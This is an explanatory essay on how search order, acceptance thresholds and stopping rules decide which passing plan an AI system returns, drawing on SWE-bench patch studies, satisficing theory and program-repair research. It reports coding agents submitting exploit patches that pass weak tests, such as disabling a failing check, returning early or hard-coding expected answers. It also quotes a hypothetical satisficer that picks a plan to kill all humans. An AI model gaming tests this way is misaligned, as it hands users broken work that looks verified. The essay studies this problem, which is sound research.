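# How search order and stopping rules determine which acceptable plan an AI returns

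## What happens when an AI searches for an acceptable plan

Many AI systems produce their answers by search. They generate candidate plans, check them, and return one that passes. A plan can be anything the system might output or carry out, such as a route, a proof or a change to a program. Usually many plans would pass, and some of them are bad because the check only approximates what people want. Which one the system returns depends on how it generates candidates, the order in which it tries them, and when it stops.

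Software repair is a convenient example because the plans are short and the checks are explicit. A user gives a coding assistant a bug report, the assistant writes a patch, and a test suite decides whether the patch is acceptable. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, works this way with real issues from 12 Python projects and tests written by the projects' own developers. One of its issues comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed the program with an error about imaginary coordinates. The function that looks for an imaginary part was at fault because, with evaluation off, it returned a value that Python treats as true, whatever the input. The developers fixed this by checking explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. A coding agent called CodeStory wrote a different patch, which skips the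 check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash, but the library then accepts points that have imaginary coordinates. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that both patches pass the benchmark's tests. Only an extra test with an imaginary coordinate distinguishes them.

A second case comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue called for new code to give another program a database password through an environment variable, which must be a string of text. The developers' patch converts the password to a string first. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches by AI agents that omit the conversion and still pass, because the only password in the original test is already a string.

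Such patches are common. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues built stronger tests and reran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top agents on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Wang and colleagues arrived at about 11% for three earlier agents by inspecting a sample of suspicious patches by hand and counting only the ones they were certain about. The difference in method probably explains part of the gap. A language model wrote the stronger tests, some of which may have been too strict, though Yu and colleagues took steps to loosen tests that were tied to one particular solution.

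Coding assistants also have many patches to choose from. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected patches from many coding agents for 619 tasks and removed near-duplicates. On average, about 45 distinct patches per task passed the official tests and 89 failed. The ratio is not a success rate, since Lu and colleagues picked the patches for variety. But an assistant facing one of these issues has dozens of passing patches within reach, so the goal "find a patch that passes" does not determine which one it returns.

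### The parts of a search

Any search of this kind has five parts, and changing any one of them can change the plan that comes out.

A language model given the same bug report twice may write two different patches, and it writes some patches far more often than others. The probabilities of these patches, before any selection takes place, are the base distribution. A base distribution need not come from a language model. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilization, uses the example of a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Quantilization means drawing at random from the best-scoring part of a base distribution.

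The proposal order is the sequence in which the system tries its candidates. It can be random, as when a model samples repeatedly. It can also follow a fixed list or adapt to the results of earlier tries.

The acceptance test is the check that a plan must pass before the system may return it. The test gives each plan a score, and a plan passes if its score is at or above some threshold. For example, the test could be a test suite, where the score might be the fraction of tests that succeed and the threshold 100%. It could also be a reward model, trained to score outputs the way people would, combined with a threshold.

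Coding agents often write their own tests while they work, but these tests are unreliable for judging patches. Lu and colleagues ran agents' tests against their pools of patches, using the official tests as the standard. The tests from the agent with the best overall result, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.21% of tasks. Rejecting a correct patch can also lead the agent to accept a wrong one, because the search continues and each further candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to pass.

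The remaining two parts are the stopping rule and the choice among the candidates that pass. A system might stop at the first candidate that passes, or it might draw a fixed number of candidates before comparing them. It might also have an attempt cap, the largest number of candidates it may try before it must give up and return nothing. If the system stops at the first candidate that passes, it has no choice to make, but if it draws a hundred and finds ten that pass, it needs a way to pick one. Taking the highest-scoring candidate and picking one at random can lead to quite different plans.

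### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) set out to replace the "economic man" of textbooks, who knows all the options and computes the best one, with a chooser who has limited knowledge and computing power and stops at an option that is good enough. His main simplification was to let pay-offs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by a boundary called the aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and treat anything above it as satisfactory.

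One of Simon's replies to the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000 was that the seller may never see the two offers side by side. If the seller has to accept or reject each offer before the next one comes, the natural rule is to take the first satisfactory one. Simon also had the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options prove easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

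The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", first appeared a year later, in an article Simon published in 1956, according to the etymology site World Wide Words. Simon claimed in the article that living things adapt well enough to satisfice but in general do not optimize.

Simon saw that the rule doesn't settle which of several acceptable options gets chosen. A chess player who finds a forced mate will generally play it without checking whether another move also forces mate. If two moves do, Simon wrote, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because "we have no theory that predicts the order" in which players examine their moves. The environment sets the order for the house seller, but the chess player's order comes from the player's own thinking, and the outcome depends on it.

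This gap mattered little for Simon's purposes. Both moves win and both offers pay real money, so whichever satisfactory option the chooser reaches first is in fact satisfactory. An AI system with an imperfect test may accept a plan that isn't. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than 60 years of research, conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the chooser does not. That gives some support to distrusting a test's finer distinctions, but it doesn't settle what happens when the test passes plans it should have failed.

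*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It proposes setting a threshold on a reward model's score instead of pushing the score as high as possible. It hypothesizes that people find most responses above a certain score acceptable, and supports this with a plot of how often responses are harmless in each range of scores. Because the plot shows averages, a few bad responses with excellent scores would barely change it, but those responses matter most once a system selects on the score.

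### A score, a threshold and a sequence

The gap that Simon had noticed came up again in March 2015, as a safety problem, in *Defining a limited satisficer*, Stuart Armstrong's post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post starts from the common picture of a satisficer as an agent that makes the least effort needed to reach its goal and disturbs the rest of the world no more than it has to. Armstrong objected that the usual definition doesn't guarantee this, because many pathological behaviours also meet the threshold. Anyone who wants the modest agent has to define and build it, and the post lists features that such an agent might have. One is that its existence should make little difference to agents with unrelated goals.

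One of the commenters, apparently a user called Vaniver, replied with a cleaner definition of the traditional idea. A satisficer consists of

- a function u(x), which gives the desirability of any solution x;
- a threshold u₀;
- a proposal sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which fixes the solution to consider at each step.

The satisficer goes through the sequence and stops at the first x for which u(x) ≥ u₀. The function, the threshold and the sequence together determine which solution it picks, but the function and threshold alone do not, unless only one solution passes. The commenter also sketched some extensions. The threshold and the next proposal could each depend on the results so far. The sequence could be partly random, in which case the definition gives a probability for each solution instead of a single answer. The sequence could also run roughly from the least disruptive solutions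 to the most disruptive, which the commenter suggested as a way to make a satisficer well behaved.

Another commenter under Armstrong's post argued that satisficers seem safe only if we assume that interfering with the outside world takes extra effort. If the goal is to make ten paperclips, both "make ten paperclips" and "make ten paperclips and kill all humans" meet it. If the two plans take about the same effort, the satisficer "may well go with whatever showed up first in its search algorithm".

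The example is shocking, but the logic is the same as in the SymPy case. A pass-or-fail test doesn't rank the plans that pass, so something else must determine which one the system returns. If the system samples at random and stops at the first pass, the base distribution determines this, and the safety of the result depends on how often the model proposes bad plans that pass compared with good ones.

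### Scores, true values and exploits

A plan's true value is how good it is for the people who asked for it, and the score only approximates this. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) makes the same distinction between a "proxy objective", which is easy to measure, and a "true objective", which is hard to measure, and warns against optimizing the proxy too much. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

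METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often code that passes its tests is still not good enough to accept. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke other code or did not fix the issue. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the figure is weak evidence about the best current systems. The kinds of failure are more informative, because they show that patches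 differ in true value by degrees, which a pass-or-fail test does not record.

A false acceptance is any bad plan that passes the test. An exploit is a plan that passes, or scores highly, because of a flaw in the test, whether or not the system intended it. Exploits are one kind of false acceptance, and honest mistakes that the test happens to miss are another. The Django patches look like honest mistakes because they do most of the job but omit a detail. CodeStory's patch for SymPy is closer to an exploit. It removes the symptom by disabling a check, leaves the cause in place, and passes only because no test covers that check. The boundary between the two kinds is blurry, but the distinction matters because they can respond differently to selection. An honest mistake may well lower a plan's score, while an exploit can score better than any honest plan. For example, a program that contains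 the expected answers to the tests can get every one right.

Selection makes some plans more likely than they were in the base distribution and others less likely. For a single plan, the density ratio measures the change: if the base distribution gives a plan probability p and the selection rule gives it probability π, the ratio is π/p. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) condenses all of these ratios into one number, by averaging their logarithms over the plans that the rule returns:

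KL = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/p(x)), summed over all plans x.

The KL divergence is zero if the rule changes nothing, and it grows as the rule shifts the output further from the base distribution. OpenAI uses it to measure how much optimization has taken place, and gives an easily calculated case in which a system keeps drawing until a candidate lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in the set. This is 0.69 nats if half of all draws land there and 4.6 nats if one in a hundred does.

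Because KL divergence is an average, it can hide a large change in the probability of a rare outcome. Suppose a disastrous plan comes up once in a million draws from the base distribution, and some selection rule returns it once in a thousand, without changing the relative probabilities of the other plans. The density ratio for the disastrous plan is 1,000, but the KL divergence is about 0.006, which looks like almost no optimization.

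### A running example

To compare selection rules on the same numbers, suppose a system draws its proposals independently from a fixed base distribution and each proposal falls into one of three groups.

| Kind of proposal | Share of the base distribution | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 90% | Below the threshold | Not counted, since the test blocks it |
| Passes honestly | 9.9% | At or above the threshold | Good |
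| Exploit | 0.1% | Above every honest pass | Bad |

A thousand proposals will contain, on average, 900 failures, 99 honest passes and one exploit. The example leaves out honest mistakes, so every false acceptance is an exploit. It also assumes that exploits get the highest scores, which is pessimistic because this won't always happen in real tests. Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic. A coding agent that reads the error message from a failed attempt before writing the next one is no longer drawing from a fixed distribution, and its share of exploits can change between attempts.

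## Stopping at the first acceptable plan

First-acceptable search tries candidates one at a time and returns the first that passes. To work out how often it returns an exploit, suppose each candidate is drawn independently from the same base distribution. Let h be the probability that a draw passes honestly and e the probability that it is an exploit, so the total pass rate is s = h + e. In the running example, h is 9.9%, e is 0.1% and s is 10%.

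### The exploit share on a single task

The search returns an exploit on attempt k if the first k − 1 draws all fail and draw k is an exploit. The probability of this is (1 − s)^(k−1) × e. Adding up these probabilities as far as an attempt cap of N gives

P(the search returns an exploit) = (e/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that the search returns anything at all, because (1 − s)^N is the chance that all N draws fail. Dividing by it leaves the exploit share, which is the fraction of returned plans that are exploits:

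exploit share = e/s.

In the running example, 1% of returned plans are exploits (0.1/10), whatever the attempt cap. The system returns a plan 10% of the time with one attempt, 65% of the time with ten and 99% of the time with 44. Allowing more attempts raises the chance that a run ends in an exploit, from 0.1% with one attempt to 1% with no cap, but only because fewer runs end with nothing. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the matching formula for correct answers. The chance of returning one rises with the number of attempts towards a ceiling equal to the fraction of passing answers that are correct.

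An uncapped search gives every failing plan probability zero and multiplies the probability of each passing plan by 1/s, which is 10 here, so the passing plans keep their proportions from the base distribution. Quantilization does the same when its top fraction q consists of exactly the plans that pass. Training can also produce this distribution. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider a model rewarded 1 for passing and 0 for failing, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the base distribution. They prove that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the model's best policy becomes the output distribution of first-acceptable search. In theory, a model trained this way on the running example would produce exploits 1% of the time on its first try.

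If only one patch is needed, a 1% chance that it is an exploit may be tolerable, but agents often build plans from many steps and commit to each before starting the next. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives a law for accepted errors and retry costs in this setting, where the agent may never find out that an earlier step was wrong. If a plan has 100 steps and each accepted step independently has a 1% chance of being an exploit, the chance that at least one is an exploit is 63%.

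### Why patience hurts across a mix of tasks

The exploit share doesn't depend on the attempt cap if there is only one task or all tasks have the same pass rates, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are like the running example and half are hard. On a hard task, honest passes and exploits each make up 0.1% of draws, so the exploit share is 50%. The system can't tell the two kinds of task apart, so it uses the same attempt cap for both.

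With one attempt per task, exploits make up 0.1% of all draws and passes make up 5.1%, the average of 10% and 0.2%. Exploits are therefore 0.1/5.1, or about 2%, of the plans returned. With unlimited attempts, the system returns a plan for every task, and the exploit share rises to 25.5%, the average of 1% and 50%.

| Attempt cap | Tasks for which the system returns a plan | Exploit share among returned plans |
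|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 59.1% | 8.5% |
| 1,000 | 93.2% | 23.7% |
| None | 100% | 25.5% |

A single draw is equally likely to be an exploit on easy and hard tasks, but honest passes are common on easy tasks and rare on hard ones. Almost all early passes come from easy tasks. The search stops on a task once a plan passes, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 draws yields plans for another 34% of tasks, and half of those plans are exploits. Although the draws are independent, repeated failures are evidence that a task is hard. After 50 failures in a row, the odds are about 176 to 1 that the task is hard, and if the next draw passes, it has a 39% chance of being an exploit.

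*The Retry Tax* (2026) measures the same selection effect in attempts per resolved task, and calls the tasks that remain unresolved a "survivor pool". In its example, half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task resolves half of them, and nine in ten of the unresolved tasks have a 10% chance. A second attempt at the unresolved tasks raises the average from 2 attempts per resolved task to about 2.5. If every task had a 50% chance, the average would stay at 2.

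How steeply the share of bad plans climbs with difficulty follows from Bayes' theorem, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) works out for mathematical problems. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability α, and the test passes every correct answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. The share of passing answers that are wrong is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

If the test passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are wrong is about 5% on a problem that the model gets right half the time, and 83% on one that it gets right once in a hundred tries. The paper is about training data, which developers often collect by sampling until a solution passes. Allowing more samples per problem adds solutions to very hard problems that would otherwise have been left out.

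False acceptances can help in one sense. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) compares ways of spreading a fixed budget of attempts over many problems. For a strategy that stays on one problem until a solution passes, false acceptances raised the number of problems solved correctly at intermediate budgets, because they ended hopeless searches sooner. But this measure counts only correct solutions and does not penalize wrong ones.

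### Why a stricter threshold can make things worse

Raising the threshold to reduce false acceptances lowers the exploit share only if it cuts exploits by a larger factor than it cuts honest passes, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two.

In the running example it does the opposite, because exploits score higher than every honest pass. If the new threshold excludes half of the honest passes, the pass rate falls to 5.05% and the exploit share doubles to about 2%. If only one honest pass in a hundred remains, the exploit share is about 50%. A threshold above the best honest score would leave only exploits, and the search would need a thousand attempts on average to find one.

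Dorner and colleagues give the general condition in terms of the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a classifier. As the threshold falls, the test passes more of the correct answers and more of the wrong ones, and the curve plots the first fraction, T, against the second, F. If the base model is right with probability π, first-acceptable search without a cap is right with probability

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

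If the curve is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens, a stricter threshold never lowers this accuracy. The curve in the running example is not concave, because the highest-scoring plans are all exploits and the curve therefore starts out flat. As the threshold becomes very strict, accuracy comes to depend only on π and the slope of the curve at its starting point. If that slope is zero, the search ends up returning only wrong answers.

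This makes it hard to predict how a strict threshold will perform. Dorner and colleagues prove that any record of accuracy at lenient thresholds fits both a possible score that eventually leads to 0% accuracy and another that leads to 100%. They also found a milder version of the problem in practice. They had Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters judge a smaller model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two judges gave the same accuracy when the search used few samples, but noticeably different accuracy when it used more.

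A strict acceptance threshold also helps only when the agent can make enough attempts. Iyengar studied a language model that judges patches on SWE-bench Verified. When the coding agent had only one attempt, accepting only patches that the judge rated at 0.5 or higher lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's planning method, which picks a threshold from a small labelled sample, used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

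### Resampling until the unit tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on accepting the first solution that passes a flawed test. Earlier research had raised the hope that a weak model could match a strong one by generating solutions until one passed. Stroebl and colleagues checked this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the acceptance test. They then used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks, to find out which passing programs were correct.

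Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 1,000 from Cohere's Command Light, which seldom passed. On MBPP+ they used 50. The models ranged from small open ones such as CodeGen to GPT-4o. For each model, they calculated the fraction of passing programs that were correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited resampling. Weaker models had a larger share of false acceptances on both benchmarks. Many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

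Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks.

They then asked how many attempts would be best if a wrong program did harm. A correct program earned 1 point, returning nothing earned 0, and a false acceptance lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. For every attempt cap up to 200, they shuffled each model's samples 1,000 times and averaged the reward. Computation didn't reduce the reward, so the only reason to stop was the risk of returning a wrong program. Even so, the best cap was often below 10. When a false acceptance lost 4 points, the best cap was at most 5 for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. In some cases it was zero, because even the first attempt did more harm than good.

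The explanation is the task-mix effect. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between, and the hard ones were still unsolved after the first few attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also built a small model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that a sample is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These values give the following chances for each attempt, provided that all earlier attempts failed:

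| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a false acceptance costs as much as a correct program is worth, the second attempt is worthwhile and the third is not. At ten times the cost, even the first attempt loses on average. (The general rule for when to give up comes later, in "Deciding when to stop if a wrong acceptance is costly".)

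The share of false acceptances rose sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those families when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Most of these false acceptances were probably mistakes rather than exploits. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten by hand and found logical errors, unhandled edge cases and programs that were too slow. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. The formula treats mistakes and exploits alike because it depends only on how often each kind of program comes up and passes. The falsely accepted programs also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well than correct ones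 did, so a separate style check might catch a few of them.

### Stronger models and better tests

The experiment is two years old, and its strongest model, GPT-4o, is far behind current ones. But stronger models may not solve the problem. Using the samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Across 17 models, the share of wrong HumanEval programs that pass the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

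Iyengar presents this as a replication, but it measures how many wrong programs pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured how many passing programs are wrong. Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes so few errors, even though the test catches a smaller fraction of them. On tasks it got right only 10% of the time, 74% of its passing programs would be wrong if its errors still passed at the same rate.

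People give stronger models harder tasks, but the tests don't necessarily improve. When Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. They also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent scored 45.89%.

Small models in 2026 also still run into the ceiling. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave 72 programming tasks to Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B and let each model draw a second answer if the first failed a set of public checks. The second draw raised Ornith's success on hidden tests by 8.3 percentage points, to 59.7%, and Gemma's by 6.9 points, to 62.5%, though with so few tasks neither gain was statistically significant. Because a wrong first answer that passed the checks never triggered a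 second attempt, even perfect second attempts could not have raised success above 76.4% for Ornith and 87.5% for Gemma. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the checks tested little more than whether the code would load.

Better tests raise the maximum accuracy a search can reach, and wrongly accepted patches can help to build them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a method in which language models look for wrong patches among those that pass, confirm each one with a counterexample and turn the counterexample into a new test. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. The models' labels are imperfect. Of 15 patches they had labelled as wrong, one human reviewer agreed on 10 and another on 12. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses generated inputs in a similar way and describes a program that passes a benchmark's whole test suite but fails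 on a new input.

More tests help less if they all miss the same errors. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks that contain a false premise, using tests written by a language model given the same premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and only a modest difference on MBPP.

Asking more judges can fail for the same reason. Iyengar found that on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of all wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised acceptances of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%, which on those pooled figures makes an accepted answer slightly less reliable. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptances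 of correct ones by 7%, and the extra verdicts raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

Tests can also reject good plans. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a test suite for coding agents that found 24 defects that made the suite reject correct work and only 2 that made it accept incorrect work. Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as less of a problem, since the system can simply try again. That is true only if the test never passes a bad plan. If it sometimes does, rejecting half of the honest plans roughly doubles a small share of exploits among the plans returned, just as a badly chosen threshold does. The agent-written tests that Lu and colleagues measured accepted about 50% of correct patches and 11% of wrong ones. If those averages held for every task, an agent that returned the first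 patch to pass would return a wrong one 19% of the time when half of its proposals were correct, and 67% of the time when one in ten was.

Searching longer can still help when the test is good. The public tests of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, rarely pass wrong programs. Iyengar used pass rates measured on real samples to simulate searches that stopped at the first program to pass these tests. Success rose from 2.8% to 15.2% as the budget per problem grew from the equivalent of 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to the equivalent of 256. The simulation counted wrong programs as failures but added no further penalty for them.

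## How the order of the search decides the result

The exploit share e/s holds only if the system draws its proposals at random. Many systems work through their candidates in a fixed order, such as from shortest to longest or from most to least likely. First-acceptable search then returns the earliest passing plan, however common each kind of plan is. Suppose the running example has a list of 1,000 plans, with one exploit among the 100 that pass. If the system shuffles the list first, it still returns the exploit 1% of the time, but with a fixed order it returns the exploit either every time or never, depending on whether the exploit comes before all the honest plans that pass.

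Running the search again doesn't help, because it ends at the same plan. Over many tasks, the exploit share is the fraction of returned plans for which an exploit came before every honest pass. This can be far above or below 1%. (Some orders adapt to earlier results, as in *PSearch* (2025), which keeps refining its most promising patch. The next section, "Retrying after seeing the test's verdict", covers these.)

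### When the shortest plan is an exploit

Suppose a system has to write a Python expression for the larger of two numbers, a and b. The test suite checks two cases: 3 and 5 should give 5, and 2 and 7 should give 7. The system tries expressions from shortest to longest and returns the first one that passes. Every single digit fails, and so does "a", but "b" gives 5 and 7, so the system returns it. This is an exploit because it passes only when the larger number comes second, as it does in both tests. A correct expression such as "max(a,b)" has eight characters and comes much later in the search. A language model asked for the same expression would almost always write a correct one, so an exploit can be very rare in the base distribution and still come first in a search by length.

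A third test with the larger number first would rule out "b", but the search would then move on to the next-shortest expression that fits. An order that favours short plans generally favours plans that do only what the tests check, because handling untested cases usually takes more code. The Django patches that left out the conversion to a string are examples. Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They found that 35% were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge conditions, and another 47% contained logic errors.

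Often the simplest way to stop a program from crashing is to skip the code that crashes. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Java charting library that crashed when asked to draw a chart without data. The repair system jKali added one line that makes the drawing method return immediately, so it never draws anything. The tests pass because they check only that no error occurs.

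However, deleting code is sometimes the right fix. T5APR, a repair system built on a small language model (Gharibi, Sadreddini and Fakhrahmad, 2023), puts a patch that deletes the faulty lines at the front of its list if the model hasn't proposed one itself. In 322 cases, this added deletion passed the tests before any other patch, and 263 of the 322 (82%) were correct, compared with 73% of the other patches that passed first. Most of the bugs came from short programs from programming competitions, and T5APR was given the exact location of each bug. A deletion could therefore remove only the faulty lines, whereas jKali could delete anything that made the tests pass. Trying short plans first is much safer if the search space already excludes the destructive ones.

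Patch size alone is a poor guide to correctness. Xiong and colleagues measured the size of 139 patches from six repair systems that had passed their tests. A size limit strict enough to reject 56.3% of the incorrect patches would also have rejected at least 66.7% of the correct ones. They add that size might still work for ranking patches for the same bug, since their test applied one limit to all bugs.

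### Choice from lists

Decision theory usually treats a choice as depending only on the set of options. In *A Model of Choice from Lists* (2006), Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant let it also depend on the order in which the chooser meets the options. Their main condition is that dividing a list into consecutive parts, choosing from each part, and then choosing among the winners in their original order always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. A chooser that meets this condition acts as if it ranked the options, with ties allowed, and settled each tie by taking either the first or the last of the tied options.

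First-acceptable search ranks all passing plans equally, above all failing ones, and returns the first passing plan in the list. Removing a plan that the search would not have returned doesn't change the result, nor does adding any number of honest plans after an exploit. Several computers can search different parts of the list at once without affecting the result, provided the system returns the passing plan that comes earliest in the list. If it returns whichever passing plan finishes testing first, plans that are quick to test have an advantage that the designers may not have intended.

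The order also acts as a second objective. A system that tries plans from shortest to longest returns the shortest of all passing plans, exactly as if its designers had told it to minimize length subject to passing the test. The same is true of any other quantity used to sort the list. The search may look modest because it stops at the first success, but it optimizes the sorting quantity as hard as possible. (Drawing uniformly from the distinct passing plans, as in "Choosing at random among all acceptable plans", avoids this.)

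### Plausible and correct patches

The best evidence on search order comes from automated program repair, because researchers can list the patches a system would consider and check which ones pass the tests. They call a patch plausible if it passes the whole test suite, and correct if it fixes the bug without introducing new ones. A plausible but incorrect patch is a false acceptance.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard studied 69 bugs in eight large open-source programs. They used two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, which pick out suspicious statements in a program and apply a fixed set of edits to them, such as adding a condition to an "if" statement. They varied the number of statements and the kinds of edit to create 16 search spaces for each bug. For 45 of the bugs, no space contained a correct patch, so no search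 order could have found one. For the other 24, a space usually held at most one correct patch and never more than four.

Most of the programs typically had hundreds to a thousand plausible patches for every correct one. The exception was the interpreter for the language php, where the ratio was only in the tens. Long and Rinard attribute this to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs' suites have between 12 and 773.

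SPR tries patches in an order its designers wrote by hand, starting with those that only change a branch condition, then those that insert "if" statements in various ways, and leaving most other edits for later. Prophet considers the same patches but sorts them by their estimated probability of being correct, which it learned from patches by human developers. The standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 bugs. The first plausible patch was correct for 11 of these in SPR's order and for 15 in Prophet's.

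These results are much better than choosing plausible patches at random would produce. Outside php, Prophet found 2,564 plausible patches in the standard space within 12 hours, and only seven (0.3%) were correct. Yet its first plausible patch was correct for five of the six bugs within reach.

That comparison somewhat favors Prophet, because bugs with many plausible patches dominate the pool. Long and Rinard also made a fairer comparison, in which a hypothetical developer reads up to ten plausible patches for each bug and stops at a correct one. In SPR's order, the developer would find a correct patch for 14 bugs, against an expected 11.8 if the same patches came in random order. In Prophet's order, the developer would find one for 16 bugs, against an expected 12.5. Most of Prophet's advantage over random order came from the programs with fewer tests, where its order led to correct patches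 for five bugs, against 2.1 for random order. In php, where the tests had already removed most of the bad patches, Prophet's order led to correct patches for 11 bugs, against 10.4 for random order.

Earlier systems had no such guidance. GenProg, which evolves patches with a genetic algorithm, searched no better than random search. Long and Rinard cite a study in which only 5 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches were correct. Most patches from GenProg and similar systems simply deleted functionality.

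### Why larger search spaces found fewer correct patches

A repair system that considers more patches can fix fewer bugs. Long and Rinard's largest search space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard one, but both repair systems they tested returned fewer correct patches when they searched it.

| Bugs | SPR, standard space | SPR, largest space | Prophet, standard space | Prophet, largest space |
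|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch in the space | 19 | 24 | 19 | 24 |
| First plausible patch was correct | 11 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| Incorrect patch passed first | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| Nothing passed within 12 hours | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

Part of the loss occurred because the search ran out of time. The largest space covers 2,000 statements per bug instead of 200, and each additional patch takes time to test.

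The rest came from what Long and Rinard call blocking, in which an incorrect patch that passes the tests comes before the correct one and ends the search. If a larger search space leaves the existing patches in the same relative order, it can add incorrect patches ahead of a correct one but cannot remove any. Enlarging the space can therefore only hurt the search for bugs whose correct patches it already contained. It helps only with bugs whose correct patches are new to the space, and those patches tend to come late in the search. One of the five new correct patches changes a statement that the system ranked 1,926th in suspiciousness.

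One of the extensions separates the effect of blocking from that of time. It allowed more kinds of comparison, such as "less than", in the conditions that the systems add to a program. With 200 statements, the search space still contained correct patches for the same 19 bugs, and Prophet found a plausible patch for all of them in time. But its first plausible patch was correct for only 11 bugs, down from 15, because incorrect patches now blocked eight correct ones instead of four. SPR considered the same new patches and stayed at 11, so the difference must come from where each system's search order placed them.

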